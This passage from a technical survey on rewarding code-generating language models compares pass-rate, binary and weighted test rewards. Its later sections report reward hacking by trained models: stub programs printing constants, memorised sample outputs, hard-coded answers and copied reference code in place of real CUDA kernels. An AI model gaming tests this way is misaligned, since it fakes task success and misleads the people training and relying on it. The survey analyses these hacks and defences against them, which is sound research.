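Li and colleagues also tried two fixes on the same model with GRPO. The first weighted the tests by difficulty, using the pass rates of three models to sort each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard. They present this as an approximation of *MiMo*'s reward, because some details of the original aren't public. The weighted reward gave 40.4 per cent pass@1 and 55.3 per cent pass@16, no better than the plain pass rate. The second fix used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It gave 40.6 and 57.8 per cent, practically the same as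 using the binary reward throughout.

### Which failures earn the higher score

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed only some of a problem's tests, so the result can't be explained by the pass rate being close to a binary reward. Among the groups whose scores weren't all equal, 77.5 per cent contained at least three different scores, and 47.2 per cent of the programs in these groups had a score strictly between 0 and 1. Since the model was getting plenty of feedback, they looked at the direction in which the feedback was pushing it.

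To do this, they took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward and picked problems where none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. These are the problems where partial credit should help most. For 392 of them, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct program $y^\ast$. Li and colleagues then applied one small update from the failed programs alone,

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

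and measured whether it had made the correct program more likely:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^\ast \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^\ast \mid x)$$

A short calculation shows what $\Delta$ depends on. For a small step size $\eta$,

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, h_i, \qquad h_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\ast \mid x)$$

The number $h_i$ is large when making program $y_i$ more likely also makes the correct program more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so anything the failed programs all share with the correct one cancels out. The update helps only if the programs that pass more tests also have larger $h_i$.

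In the experiment, $\Delta$ was close to zero for most problems. When Li and colleagues added a reworded version of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under both the pass-rate and the binary reward. This increase is less informative than the near-zero result, since reinforcing a close copy of a program should make the program itself more likely. But the near-zero result comes from one checkpoint and one correct program per problem, so an update could have made a different correct program more likely without affecting $\Delta$.

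Li and colleagues repeated the measurement for each failed program separately on 20 of the problems. Many groups contained some programs that pushed towards the correct solution and some that pushed away from it. To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failure with the correct program and classify what had gone wrong. They counted a failure as helpful if it was close to the correct program and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic, was fitted to the tests or was too slow.

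Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful failed programs. In 116 of these (36.5 per cent), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In the other 202, the best helpful program scored at least as high. The pass rate therefore doesn't consistently favour harmful programs, but it does so often enough to matter.

One problem is to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given matrix, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the entries together and then divided the product by each entry. The integers became so large that the program ran out of time on the biggest cases, but it still passed 84 per cent of the tests. Another program was closer to a proper solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Under the pass-rate reward, the model learned to write more programs like the first and fewer like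 the second.

Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in all 392 problems. In 57.4 per cent of them, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. This figure fell as low as 21.5 per cent when they varied the instructions to the judge and also tried GPT-5.4 as the judge, whereas the 36.5 per cent figure ranged only from 28.8 to 37.4 per cent. The criterion is also easy to meet, since one program of each kind among sixteen is enough. "Harmful" is a strong word for a program that merely uses a different algorithm from the reference, because a problem can have several good algorithms.

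Despite these reservations, the analysis explains why more feedback didn't produce better models. A pass rate measures how many inputs a program handles, but training needs a measure of how much the program would have to change to handle them all.

### Correcting for large numbers of easy tests

If the problem is that the pass rate ranks failed programs badly, weighting the tests better might fix it. *Beyond Binary* (Wang et al.) argues that the usual weightings fail because most tests are easy, and proposes a method called VeRPO to correct for this.

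Let $\rho_j$ be the fraction of the group's programs that pass test $j$. With weights $w_j$, the group's average score is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, s_j(y_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, \rho_j,$$

so before any normalization the advantage of program $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,\big(s_j(y_i) - \rho_j\big)$$

Easy tests have a high $\rho_j$, and there are usually many of them. Wang and colleagues counted a test as easy if over 80 per cent of the programs Qwen3-8B wrote before training passed it. For 53 per cent of the problems in TACO, a collection of competition problems, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy. Easy tests therefore make up most of the average $\bar r$, and a program beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests than the other programs. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

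The bias comes from easy tests that a few programs fail. If a hundred such tests check the same thing, a program with one small mistake can lose credit for all of them. Tests that every program passes raise the average but cause no bias, because they add the same amount to each score and to the average, which cancels when the average is subtracted.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias with a problem that has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95 per cent of programs, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20 per cent. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A's pass rate is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for B.

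An obvious remedy is to give easy tests less weight, for instance $w_j = e^{-\alpha\rho_j}$ with $\alpha = 2$. An easy test is then worth 0.15 and a hard one 0.67. A still wins, because it has so many easy passes. VeRPO also divides each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate:

$$w'_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{j'=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_{j'})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

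Here $\sigma$ sets how close two pass rates must be to count as similar, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. In the example, $\hat N$ is about 100 for the easy tests and 10 for the hard ones. The hundred easy tests are now worth about 0.15 in total, and the ten hard tests about 0.67.

| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 13.50 | 10.85 |
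| Weighted by difficulty and corrected for number | 0.14 | 0.41 |

(The last two rows aren't divided by the total weight, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

Whether B deserves to win is a separate matter. It fails half of the easy tests, and nothing in the calculation shows that it would be easier to repair than A. The correction favours programs that do something the rest of the group can't, which may or may not be progress towards a full pass. VeRPO guards against this by adding a second term based on the binary reward, so that the total advantage is

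$$A = A_{\text{full}} + \beta\, A_{\text{tests}}$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. Both terms subtract the group's average, and neither divides by the standard deviation.

The main experiments gave Qwen3-8B up to four attempts at each problem and showed it the test results after each one. With a binary reward, 60 to 70 per cent of groups were degenerate. With VeRPO, the share stayed below 25 per cent for most of training. On a set of Codeforces contest problems, pass@1 was 31.6 per cent for the binary reward and 40.4 per cent for VeRPO. Wang and colleagues also tested other scores for the individual attempts, with and without VeRPO's binary term:

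| Score for each attempt | On its own | With the binary term |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 |
| Pass rate | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Weighted by difficulty and corrected for number | 37.6 | 40.4 |

The plain pass rate alone was worse than the binary reward, which agrees with Li and colleagues. Adding the plain pass rate to the binary term raised the result from 34.7 to 35.8, while adding the corrected score raised it by nearly six points. VeRPO without any partial credit (the first row) still beat the binary baseline by three points. Other parts of the method, such as a bonus for succeeding in fewer attempts, presumably account for those three points, so partial credit explains roughly two thirds of the total gain.

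Some of that share may have more to do with when the model is scored than with how finely. When the model has four attempts, VeRPO scores each one separately, whereas the binary reward gives one score for the whole sequence. VeRPO's scores therefore also show which attempts were better. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested models with only one attempt, which removes this difference. VeRPO's average lead over the binary reward across six benchmarks was then 1.26 points, compared with 3.12 points with four attempts. The one-attempt lead is the better estimate of what a finer score adds, though it also reflects the reweighting and the binary term.

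The two studies got different results with difficulty weights. Li and colleagues found no benefit, while Wang and colleagues found that the weights helped on Codeforces even without the correction for number (35.2 against 31.6). On the hard subset of BigCodeBench, the same weights did worse than the binary reward (41.6 against 43.3). One difference is that Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training, whereas Wang and colleagues recalculated theirs for every group. Fixed weights become outdated as the model improves, because a test that was hard at the start may be easy a few hundred updates later.

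### Pass rate as a warm-up

Both studies used models that could already solve some of the training problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead chose problems that their model couldn't solve at all. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for describing these factories, so the model couldn't have seen solutions during its earlier training.

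In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each.

The model made no progress with the binary reward, as the formula for degenerate groups would predict. It did learn from the pass-rate reward, but its progress levelled off after about 100 updates, when fewer than 0.01 per cent of attempts passed every test. Sun and colleagues then continued training that model with the binary reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the puzzles, including those in the test set. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

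The rarity of full passes may help explain the plateau. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts. If the warm-up raised the success rate to 0.01 per cent, a full pass would occur about once every 13 updates. In a group with one success and fifteen failures, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +3.9 and each failure −0.26, so these rare successes have a strong effect. Each one makes the next slightly more likely, and this kind of growth looks flat for a long time before it becomes visible. Clay and colleagues' film-line experiment had a similar plateau.

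The warm-up never taught the model to solve the puzzles, but it apparently raised the success rate from practically zero to a level where the model could learn from the binary reward. It did not do this in PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. There the test pass rate rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never produced a solution that passed every test.

A warm-up can also help when the starting success rate is low but not zero. In REGEX, a related family where the factory must recognise a more general kind of pattern, training with the binary reward made slow progress from the start, with occasional setbacks. Training was faster and steadier after a 100-update warm-up with the pass rate as the reward.

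Sun and colleagues also got the model started on HAS without partial credit, by having it practise on basic puzzles and then on REGEX. It then learned HAS almost completely. When they replaced REGEX with a similarly difficult family that involved comparing numbers, the model made little progress on HAS. The practice had to resemble the target, and a trainer won't always have a suitable set of easier problems. The main practical advantage of a pass-rate warm-up is that it needs only the tests for the target problems.

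### Why a warm-up helped in one study and made no difference in the other

Li and colleagues tried the same schedule, pass rate first and binary reward afterwards, and it ended level with the binary reward alone. The most obvious difference is the initial solve rate. In their experiments the binary reward worked from the beginning, so the model must already have been solving some problems. A warm-up could therefore do little to improve the run as a whole.

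That can't be the full explanation, because their training set also contained problems the model never solved. A warm-up might have made some of those solvable. But contest problems call for many different algorithms, and a first success on a problem about shortest paths does little to help with one about string matching. The HAS puzzles can all be solved with the same strategy, so when the model solves one, the update also makes it better at the other 741. A few successes anywhere in the set can therefore be enough for the solve rate to start rising.

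The amount of training also matters. Sun and colleagues' model went through the puzzles about 29 times during its 450 flat updates. Li and colleagues' model went through its problems about nine times after the switch to the binary reward. If each hard problem needs its own breakthrough, nine passes with sixteen attempts per problem may be too few. Sun and colleagues make the related point that mixed training sets dilute the rare successes on any one hard problem.

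How the tests relate to one another may be a third factor. If they all pass or fail together, the pass rate is nearly binary and a warm-up adds nothing, but Li and colleagues' scores varied too much for that to be their problem. A warm-up works best when the model can learn to pass the tests one at a time, with each new pass bringing the program closer to a complete solution. For example, a factory that recognises the first three colours of a five-colour pattern would be a natural step towards one that recognises all five. Dividing enormous integers passes 84 per cent of the tests but isn't a step towards a fast algorithm. Neither study compares the two kinds of test suite directly, so this remains a conjecture.

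The REGEX result suggests that uniformity matters more than starting from exactly zero, because a warm-up helped there even though the model already had some successes. PREPEND shows that uniformity isn't enough. Separating the factors would require running the same schedule on uniform and mixed problem sets with matched starting success rates, which none of these studies did.

### Software-engineering agents

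Li and colleagues left open whether their result extends to agents that work on whole code repositories. Such an agent reads, edits and runs the code, then submits a set of changes called a patch. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a binary reward as standard for this work. To earn the reward, the patch must pass both the fail-to-pass tests, which check the requested change and fail before the patch is applied, and the pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing functions still work.

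In October 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues compared test-based rewards on this kind of task in *CodeLift*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. Rewarding the plain pass rate worked much worse here than in contest programming, and performance collapsed early in training. Weighting the tests by fixed difficulties also led to a clear drop in performance.

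One likely reason is that most tests in a repository check existing functions. Suppose an issue has 48 pass-to-pass tests and 2 fail-to-pass tests. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.96, while an agent that makes the requested change but breaks three old tests scores 0.94. The reward then discourages the agent from editing the code. Xu and colleagues identify two other causes: many tests can check the same function, and easy tests outnumber hard ones.

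Taking the harmonic mean of the two pass rates fixes the first problem, since an agent that passes no fail-to-pass tests scores 0. This prevented the collapse, but the model only matched the pass@1 of one trained with the binary reward. A model trained with an adaptation of VeRPO's weights also matched the binary-reward model on SWE-bench Verified, but beat it by three points on SWE-bench Pro.

Xu and colleagues' own method, CodeLift, groups tests by their behaviour. If two tests pass and fail on exactly the same patches, they count as one group. Patches with identical results also count as one. Each group of tests $g$ gets a weight in proportion to the fraction $d_g$ of patch groups that fail it:

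$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

Suppose three patches address the same issue, which has ten old tests that always pass or fail together and two new tests, X and Y. Patch 1 passes only the old tests. Patch 2 passes both new tests but fails the old ones. Patch 3 passes the old tests and X. One patch in three fails the old tests, one in three fails X and two in three fail Y, so the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

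| Patch | Pass rate | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: old tests only | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2: both new tests, old ones broken | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 3: old tests and X | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The ten old tests no longer outweigh everything else. VeRPO groups tests by how often programs pass them, so it would treat the old tests and X as similar because each fails on one patch in three. CodeLift separates them because they fail on different patches. Patch 2 now ranks first, which is right only if the damage to the existing functions is easy to undo.

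CodeLift also scores snapshots of the repository taken when the agent tested its own work, and gives different parts of an attempt different advantages, so it is more than an outcome reward. The results below are percentages.

| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@8 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 34.6 | 56.8 | 16.5 | 41.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.5 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 38.7 |
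| VeRPO-style weights | 34.5 | 55.4 | 19.5 | 42.9 |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.6 | 58.4 | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| CodeLift | 38.3 | 62.8 | 20.2 | 43.2 |

The last two rows both use snapshots, so the difference between them, 2.75 points of pass@1 on Verified and 0.8 on Pro, comes mainly from how they weight the tests. Snapshots added 1.1 and 2.4 points to the harmonic mean, so finer outcome scores can't explain all of CodeLift's 3.7-point lead over the binary reward on Verified. Xu and colleagues also implemented the competing rewards themselves, and adapting VeRPO to a setting it wasn't designed for may have understated its performance.

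In both contest programming and repository work, a plain pass rate used as the reward throughout training is no better than a binary reward and sometimes far worse. The weightings that beat the binary reward recalculate each test's value from the model's current attempts and keep large numbers of similar tests from dominating the score.

Another approach keeps the reward binary and changes where attempts start. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, replay the opening part of the agent's earlier attempts so that about half of each group succeeds. The "pass rate" in their title is the share of attempts that succeed, not the share of tests passed. New attempts start partway through a successful one if most attempts at the task fail, and partway through a failed one if most succeed. Only full passes earn a reward, so a slow program that passes 84 per cent of the tests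 earns none. But the method needs a successful attempt to replay before it can give the agent a head start, and on puzzles like HAS the starting model had none.

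## Earning test credit without solving the problem

A program can earn partial credit without being a serious attempt at the problem. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Agnostics*, while training models to write in programming languages with little public code, such as Lua and Fortran. Their standard reward was binary, but in a side experiment training Qwen3-4B on contest problems in Lua, they also gave 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer. Programs that passed every test still earned 1, and those that crashed earned 0.

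The model learned to earn the 0.2 in partial credit without solving the problem. In the outputs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected, it often called its answer a "draft", then wrote a program that just printed a fixed string such as "0". During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the average reward from full passes. The table gives the percentage of full passes after training.

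| Training reward | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6 | 20.2 |

The drop on the Codeforces problems is large, but the drop on LiveCodeBench could be mostly noise, since two more runs with the binary reward and the same settings scored 19.9 and 21.6.

### When a stub pays

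A program that prints "0" and stops is a stub. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability $q$ and crashes with probability $e$, counting a timeout as a crash. Otherwise it prints a wrong answer and earns 0.2. The stub never crashes and, on most problems, never succeeds, so it always earns 0.2. It beats the honest attempt when

$$0.2 > q + 0.2\,(1 - q - e) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{e}{4}$$

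The stub earns more than honest attempts only if some of them crash. If 30 per cent crash, the stub earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 7.5 per cent of the time. Crashes are common when a model has barely learned a programming language, so rewarding programs for running is a particularly bad idea in that setting.

With a credit of $c$ instead of 0.2, the threshold becomes $q < ec/(1-c)$. Cutting the credit to 0.05 lowers the threshold from $e/4$ to $e/19$. But as with any partial credit, GRPO cancels the effect of the smaller credit in groups without a full pass. If 22 of 32 rollouts in such a group run and 10 crash, each program that runs gets an advantage of +0.67 and each crash gets −1.48, whether $c$ is 0.2 or 0.02. A stub gets the same +0.67 as a serious program with a wrong answer, and it never gets the −1.48 because it doesn't crash.

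Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues went back to the binary reward and instead helped the model with its worst languages, OCaml and Fortran, by adding tips on common mistakes to the prompt. The model could then begin learning from a starting accuracy as low as 0.09 per cent. Each update used four problems with 32 rollouts each, so at that accuracy a full pass would occur about once in nine updates. That was probably enough because every problem in the set requires the same language, so solving one teaches the model syntax it needs for the others.

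In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. When they rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model optimized for those goals and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

Luo, Tan and colleagues gave no partial credit when they trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a contest-programming model with 14 billion parameters. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, a program earned a reward only if it passed all of a problem's 15 most challenging tests, chosen by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. The stated aim was to keep the model from learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

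### Constants and memorised samples

A plain pass rate gives no credit for merely running, but a stub can still pass some tests by luck. Suppose a problem asks a yes-or-no question and the right answer is "NO" in six of its ten tests. A program that always prints "NO" scores 0.6. If an honest attempt solves the problem with probability $q$ and scores 0.4 on average when it fails, its expected reward is $q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is less than 0.6 whenever $q$ is below one third. Under a binary reward, the program that always prints "NO" scores 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward.

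In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in the output of a model they had trained on pass rates. They inspected 700 attempts, four at each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, and found a hacking pattern in 60 of them. In 56 cases the program contained memorised sample inputs and outputs, and in the other four it printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Of the 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test. The remaining one also contained a correct general algorithm, so its memorised samples made no difference.

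The hacks therefore barely raised the model's benchmark score. It's less clear how much reward they earned in training, or whether rewarding the pass rate caused them. The audit covers only the model trained on pass rates, and a model trained with a binary reward might memorise samples just as often.

The pass rate wasn't the only part of the reward that could encourage stubs. Wu and colleagues used

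$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if there is no code or it doesn't compile} \\ 0 & \text{if it compiles but passes no tests} \\ 5 \times \text{pass rate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding 2 to every score and dividing by 7 makes the scale easier to read without changing GRPO's advantages. A missing program then scores 0, a useless program that compiles scores 0.29, and a full pass scores 1. The penalty for missing code works like a 0.29 credit for compiling, which is larger than the 0.2 credit in the Lua experiment.

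This matters most when the model is about to run out of space for its answer. It then has little chance of finding a correct solution and a high chance of producing no code at all, so any program is better than none. Wu and colleagues describe a failed attempt in which the model, nearing its limit, broke off its reasoning with the words "Given the time" and turned to a solution for the sample input. Some of the memorised samples may have arisen this way, though the audit doesn't trace their origin.

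### A hack that passes everything

The hacks described so far earn only partial credit, so a binary reward gives them 0. A hack that passes all the tests earns 1 under either kind of reward. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from LiveCodeBench problems, gives models many opportunities to get around the tests, and some models did so by hard-coding the expected answers.

A binary reward can give a hack of this kind more influence than a pass-rate reward would. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes every test by hacking and the other 15 fail without hacking. Under the binary reward, GRPO gives the hack an advantage of +3.9, the same as any lone success in a group of that size. If the trainer uses the pass rate instead, and seven of the failures score 0.4 while eight score 0.6, the hack's advantage falls to about +3.0.

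| Rollouts | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, passing every test | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| 8 honest programs, passing 60 per cent | −0.26 | +0.41 |
| 7 honest programs, passing 40 per cent | −0.26 | −0.90 |

Replacing the binary reward with the pass rate lowers the hack's advantage by about a fifth. The bigger change is that training now encourages the eight better failures instead of discouraging them. Their advantages add up to +3.3, slightly more than the hack's.

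This protection works only if the honest programs have different scores. If all 15 scored 0.5, the hack's advantage would be +3.9 again. Under RLOO, using the pass rate cuts the hack's advantage from 1 to 0.49 in the example, and would still halve it if all 15 honest programs scored 0.5.

The binary reward has a second disadvantage on problems the model can't solve honestly. Every attempt in a group without a hack gets the same reward, so the model learns only from groups that contain one. With the pass rate as the reward, the model also learns from groups without a hack, although Li and colleagues found that what it learns from failed programs isn't always useful.

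Baronio and colleagues suggest that this mechanism explains what happened in their early experiments. The task was to write a CUDA kernel that does the same computation as a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Instead of writing a kernel, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program, sometimes wrapping it in error-handling code, or inherited its method. When the model couldn't write a correct kernel, these copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and normalization then reinforced them disproportionately. Baronio and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately.

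Their reward wasn't quite binary either. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where the fraction is the kernel's speed relative to PyTorch. A copy of the reference runs at about the same speed as the reference, so it scores about 1.3 if the grader accepts it. An honest, correct kernel that runs at half the speed scores only 0.8. The copy would thus beat some honest successes as well as the failures.

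Partial credit wouldn't have removed this hack, since a copy that the grader accepts gets full marks under either reward. It might have given the model something else to learn from, but when Baronio and colleagues gave credit for compiling and running, that led to the other problem. Whether a binary or a graded reward is safer therefore depends on which hacks the model can find. The binary reward is safer if the model can easily pass a few tests by luck but can't fool the whole suite. If it can fool the whole suite, the binary reward doesn't protect against the hack and may make it spread faster.

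### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test can fail a correct program or pass a wrong one, and it affects the two rewards differently. Wu and colleagues generated their training problems with language models, so they had no official solutions to compute the expected outputs from. For each test input, they ran several model-written solutions and took the most common output as the correct one. They checked this method on 500 existing problems with known answers. With eight solutions per problem, 5.27 per cent of the expected outputs were wrong.

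If errors are independent, the probability that all $K$ expected outputs in a suite are correct is $0.9473^K$.

| Tests in the suite | All expected outputs correct | Average pass rate of a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.95 |

If one test in a suite of ten has the wrong expected output, a correct program's binary reward falls from 1 to 0, while its pass rate falls only to 0.9. Adding tests makes it harder for a wrong program to pass them all, but it also makes it more likely that at least one test is wrong, in which case no correct program can earn the binary reward.

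Wu and colleagues point out that all the rollouts in a group are scored on the same tests, so some of the error that faulty tests introduce into the pass rate cancels out. Suppose two of eight programs are correct but score 0.9 because of a faulty test, while the other six score 0.5. GRPO gives the correct programs an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the correct ones had scored 1. Under the binary reward, all eight would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

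The cancellation fails if some programs agree with the faulty test. This is a risk when the expected outputs come from a vote, because many models may make the same error. Suppose one of the six wrong programs makes that error and passes all ten tests. The correct programs still score 0.9 and the other five wrong programs score 0.5. Under the binary reward, the mistaken program gets +2.65, while the correct programs get −0.38, the same as the other five. Under the pass rate, the mistaken program gets +1.59 and the correct ones get +1.12. Both rewards rank the mistaken program first, but only the binary reward pushes the model away from correct solutions.

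Assuming that errors are independent probably exaggerates how many suites contain one. When Wu and colleagues checked 150 of their own synthetic problems by hand, they judged the expected outputs correct for 87 per cent, well above the 58 per cent in the table for even a ten-test suite. Errors evidently cluster in certain problems. In 94 per cent of the faulty cases, the problem asked for a function without specifying how to read input and print results, and the expected outputs were empty. An empty program would pass such tests and a correct one would fail them, so neither reward is reliable on these problems. Wu and colleagues added a filter to remove these problems.

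The error rate is also uncertain. In a comparison of different sets of voting models, again on 500 problems with known answers, 7 to 10 per cent of the outputs were wrong. The rate was lowest when the votes came from two families of models instead of one, presumably because models from different families share fewer mistakes.

While preparing DeepCoder's training data, Luo and colleagues also found that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets often produced no reward or a misleading one, which destabilised training. They therefore kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This check removes problems where a binary reward would penalise the official solution, so it reduces one of the main advantages of a pass rate. However, it doesn't reveal missing tests, and it requires a trustworthy solution for every problem.

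### Making hacks less profitable

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against hard-coded answers. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) trains models to revise their programs over several attempts. After each attempt, the model sees one failing public test, but its reward is computed from its pass rate on hidden tests. Memorising the public test therefore earns nothing unless the hidden tests repeat it. Wu and colleagues' audit suggests that this would work against most of the hacks they found, since 59 of the 60 programs would have scored 0.

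When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave credit for passing only the public tests, their models hard-coded the answers. Hidden tests don't stop a program that always prints "NO" from earning credit, or a brute-force program that handles the small inputs but runs out of time on the large ones.

Trainers can also remove the credit for running or compiling, as Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues and Baronio and colleagues did. This stops stubs from earning a reward but leaves the problem the credit was meant to solve. In Baronio and colleagues' single-attempt training, many kernels that needed only a small fix to work still scored 0, and the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps.

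They got past this plateau by letting the model revise each kernel and crediting early attempts for what came of them. An attempt's reward is its own score plus the scores of later attempts, each multiplied by 0.4 for every step of delay:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i$$

If a broken kernel is followed by a correct one that scores 1.3 on the next attempt, the broken kernel earns 0.52. A kernel that merely compiles earns nothing unless a correct kernel follows. The formula can still credit a useless attempt that comes before a good one. Attempts before a hacked kernel would also receive part of its reward, so the method needs a grader that recognises hacks.

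Baronio and colleagues improved their scoring by adding rules. After they switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, the model sometimes rewrote only the simple operations as a CUDA kernel and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. They then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. Rules like this work only for hacks that the trainers have already noticed.

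A third defence is to keep the pass rate but reserve most of the reward for a full pass. If a program that fails any test earns a fifth of its pass rate, the program that always prints "NO" scores 0.12 instead of 0.6. An honest attempt then earns more on average if the model solves the problem more than about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent before. Under GRPO, this doesn't help in groups without a full pass, where the program that always prints "NO" still gets a positive advantage if it scores above the group average. VeRPO avoids that problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

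Reserving most of the reward for full passes also brings back the weakness of the binary reward. In the earlier group of 16, the honest failures would score 0.08 and 0.12 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. The advantage of the hack that passes every test would rise from 3.0 to almost 3.9.

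## Rewarding numerical closeness and overlap with a reference

For many tasks, the trainer has no tests for computing a pass rate but does have a reference answer, such as a number, a text, or a box drawn around an object in an image. The reward can then measure how close the model's output is to the reference.

### Measures of distance and overlap

When the answer is a number, the reward can decrease as the absolute error, $|\hat a - a|$, or the relative error, $|\hat a - a|/|a|$, grows. Missing by 5 is a relative error of 50 per cent if the true value is 10, but 0.5 per cent if it is 1,000. A tolerance band gives full credit to any answer within a fixed distance of the true value and none to the rest, so the reward is still binary, with a looser definition of success. Several nested bands make a graded reward, for instance 1 for an answer within 1 per cent of the true value and 0.5 for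 any other answer within 10 per cent.

Edit distance, which Clay and colleagues used in their film-line experiment, does the same for text. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1.

For answers made up of several items, the usual measure is F1. If $A$ is the set of items in the answer and $B$ the set in the reference, then

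$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the reference lists four cities, an answer that names three of them and one other city scores 0.75. Missing and extra items both lower the score. In question answering, the items are usually the words of a short answer.

Intersection over union (IoU) applies a similar idea to regions of an image:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

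If a model draws a 10-by-10-pixel box that is the right size but 2 pixels too far left, its box and the reference box share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. Trainers often set a threshold on IoU, typically 0.5, which makes the reward a tolerance band.

### Numerical closeness in CADENCE

Under Jha and Kumar's closeness score, $p = 1/(1 + |\hat a - a|/\max(|a|, 1))$, an answer of 8 earns 0.875 if the true answer is 7. An answer of 0 earns 0.5 whenever the true answer is 1 or more, because the error then equals the true value, and it earns more when the true answer is closer to 0. A model could therefore earn at least 0.5 on every question by always answering 0. This follows from the formula, and Jha and Kumar don't report a model that did it.

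Their full reward makes the trick unattractive. With their settings, a rollout earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.30 + 0.15\,C & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.10\,p & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the share of the group's four rollouts that give the group's most common answer. A right answer earns between 0.34 and 0.45, an answer of 8 instead of 7 earns about 0.09, and an answer of 0 earns 0.05. An honest attempt beats a constant 0 if it succeeds more than about 15 per cent of the time, even if its failures earn nothing.

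Over the first 100 training steps, about 49 per cent of rollouts were right. Another 6 per cent were wrong but had a closeness above 0.1, which raised the share of rewarded rollouts from 49 to 55 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 38 per cent, which doesn't match this measurement.)

A closeness above 0.1 is very easy to reach. If the true answer is 7, any number between −56 and 70 is close enough. Yet only 12 per cent of the wrong rollouts reached it, which suggests that most of the others contained no usable number, perhaps because training cut responses off at 192 tokens. If so, the closeness term may mainly reward the model for finishing with a number, and a flat credit for any number might work just as well.

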